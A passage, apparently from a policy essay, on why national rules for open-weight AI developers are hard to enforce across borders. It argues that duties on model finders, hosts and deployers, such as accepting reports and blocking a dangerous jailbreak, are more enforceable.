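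Developers in other countries may ignore the rules. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practices between jurisdictions and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Governments are writing shared guidance for outside evaluators, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), doesn't include China. If one country imposed strict duties on its open-weight developers, companies there might download more foreign models.

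Z.AI's support for stricter thresholds suggests that some Chinese developers would accept common standards, but its framework is voluntary. Rules for finders, hosts and deployers would be easier to enforce than rules for foreign developers. A European government can't readily make Moonshot delay a release in Beijing, but it can require a European host to accept reports about Kimi K3.1 Pro, warn its customers and block a dangerous jailbreak on its own servers. A finder in Europe can withhold a prompt or publish a warning without Moonshot's cooperation.
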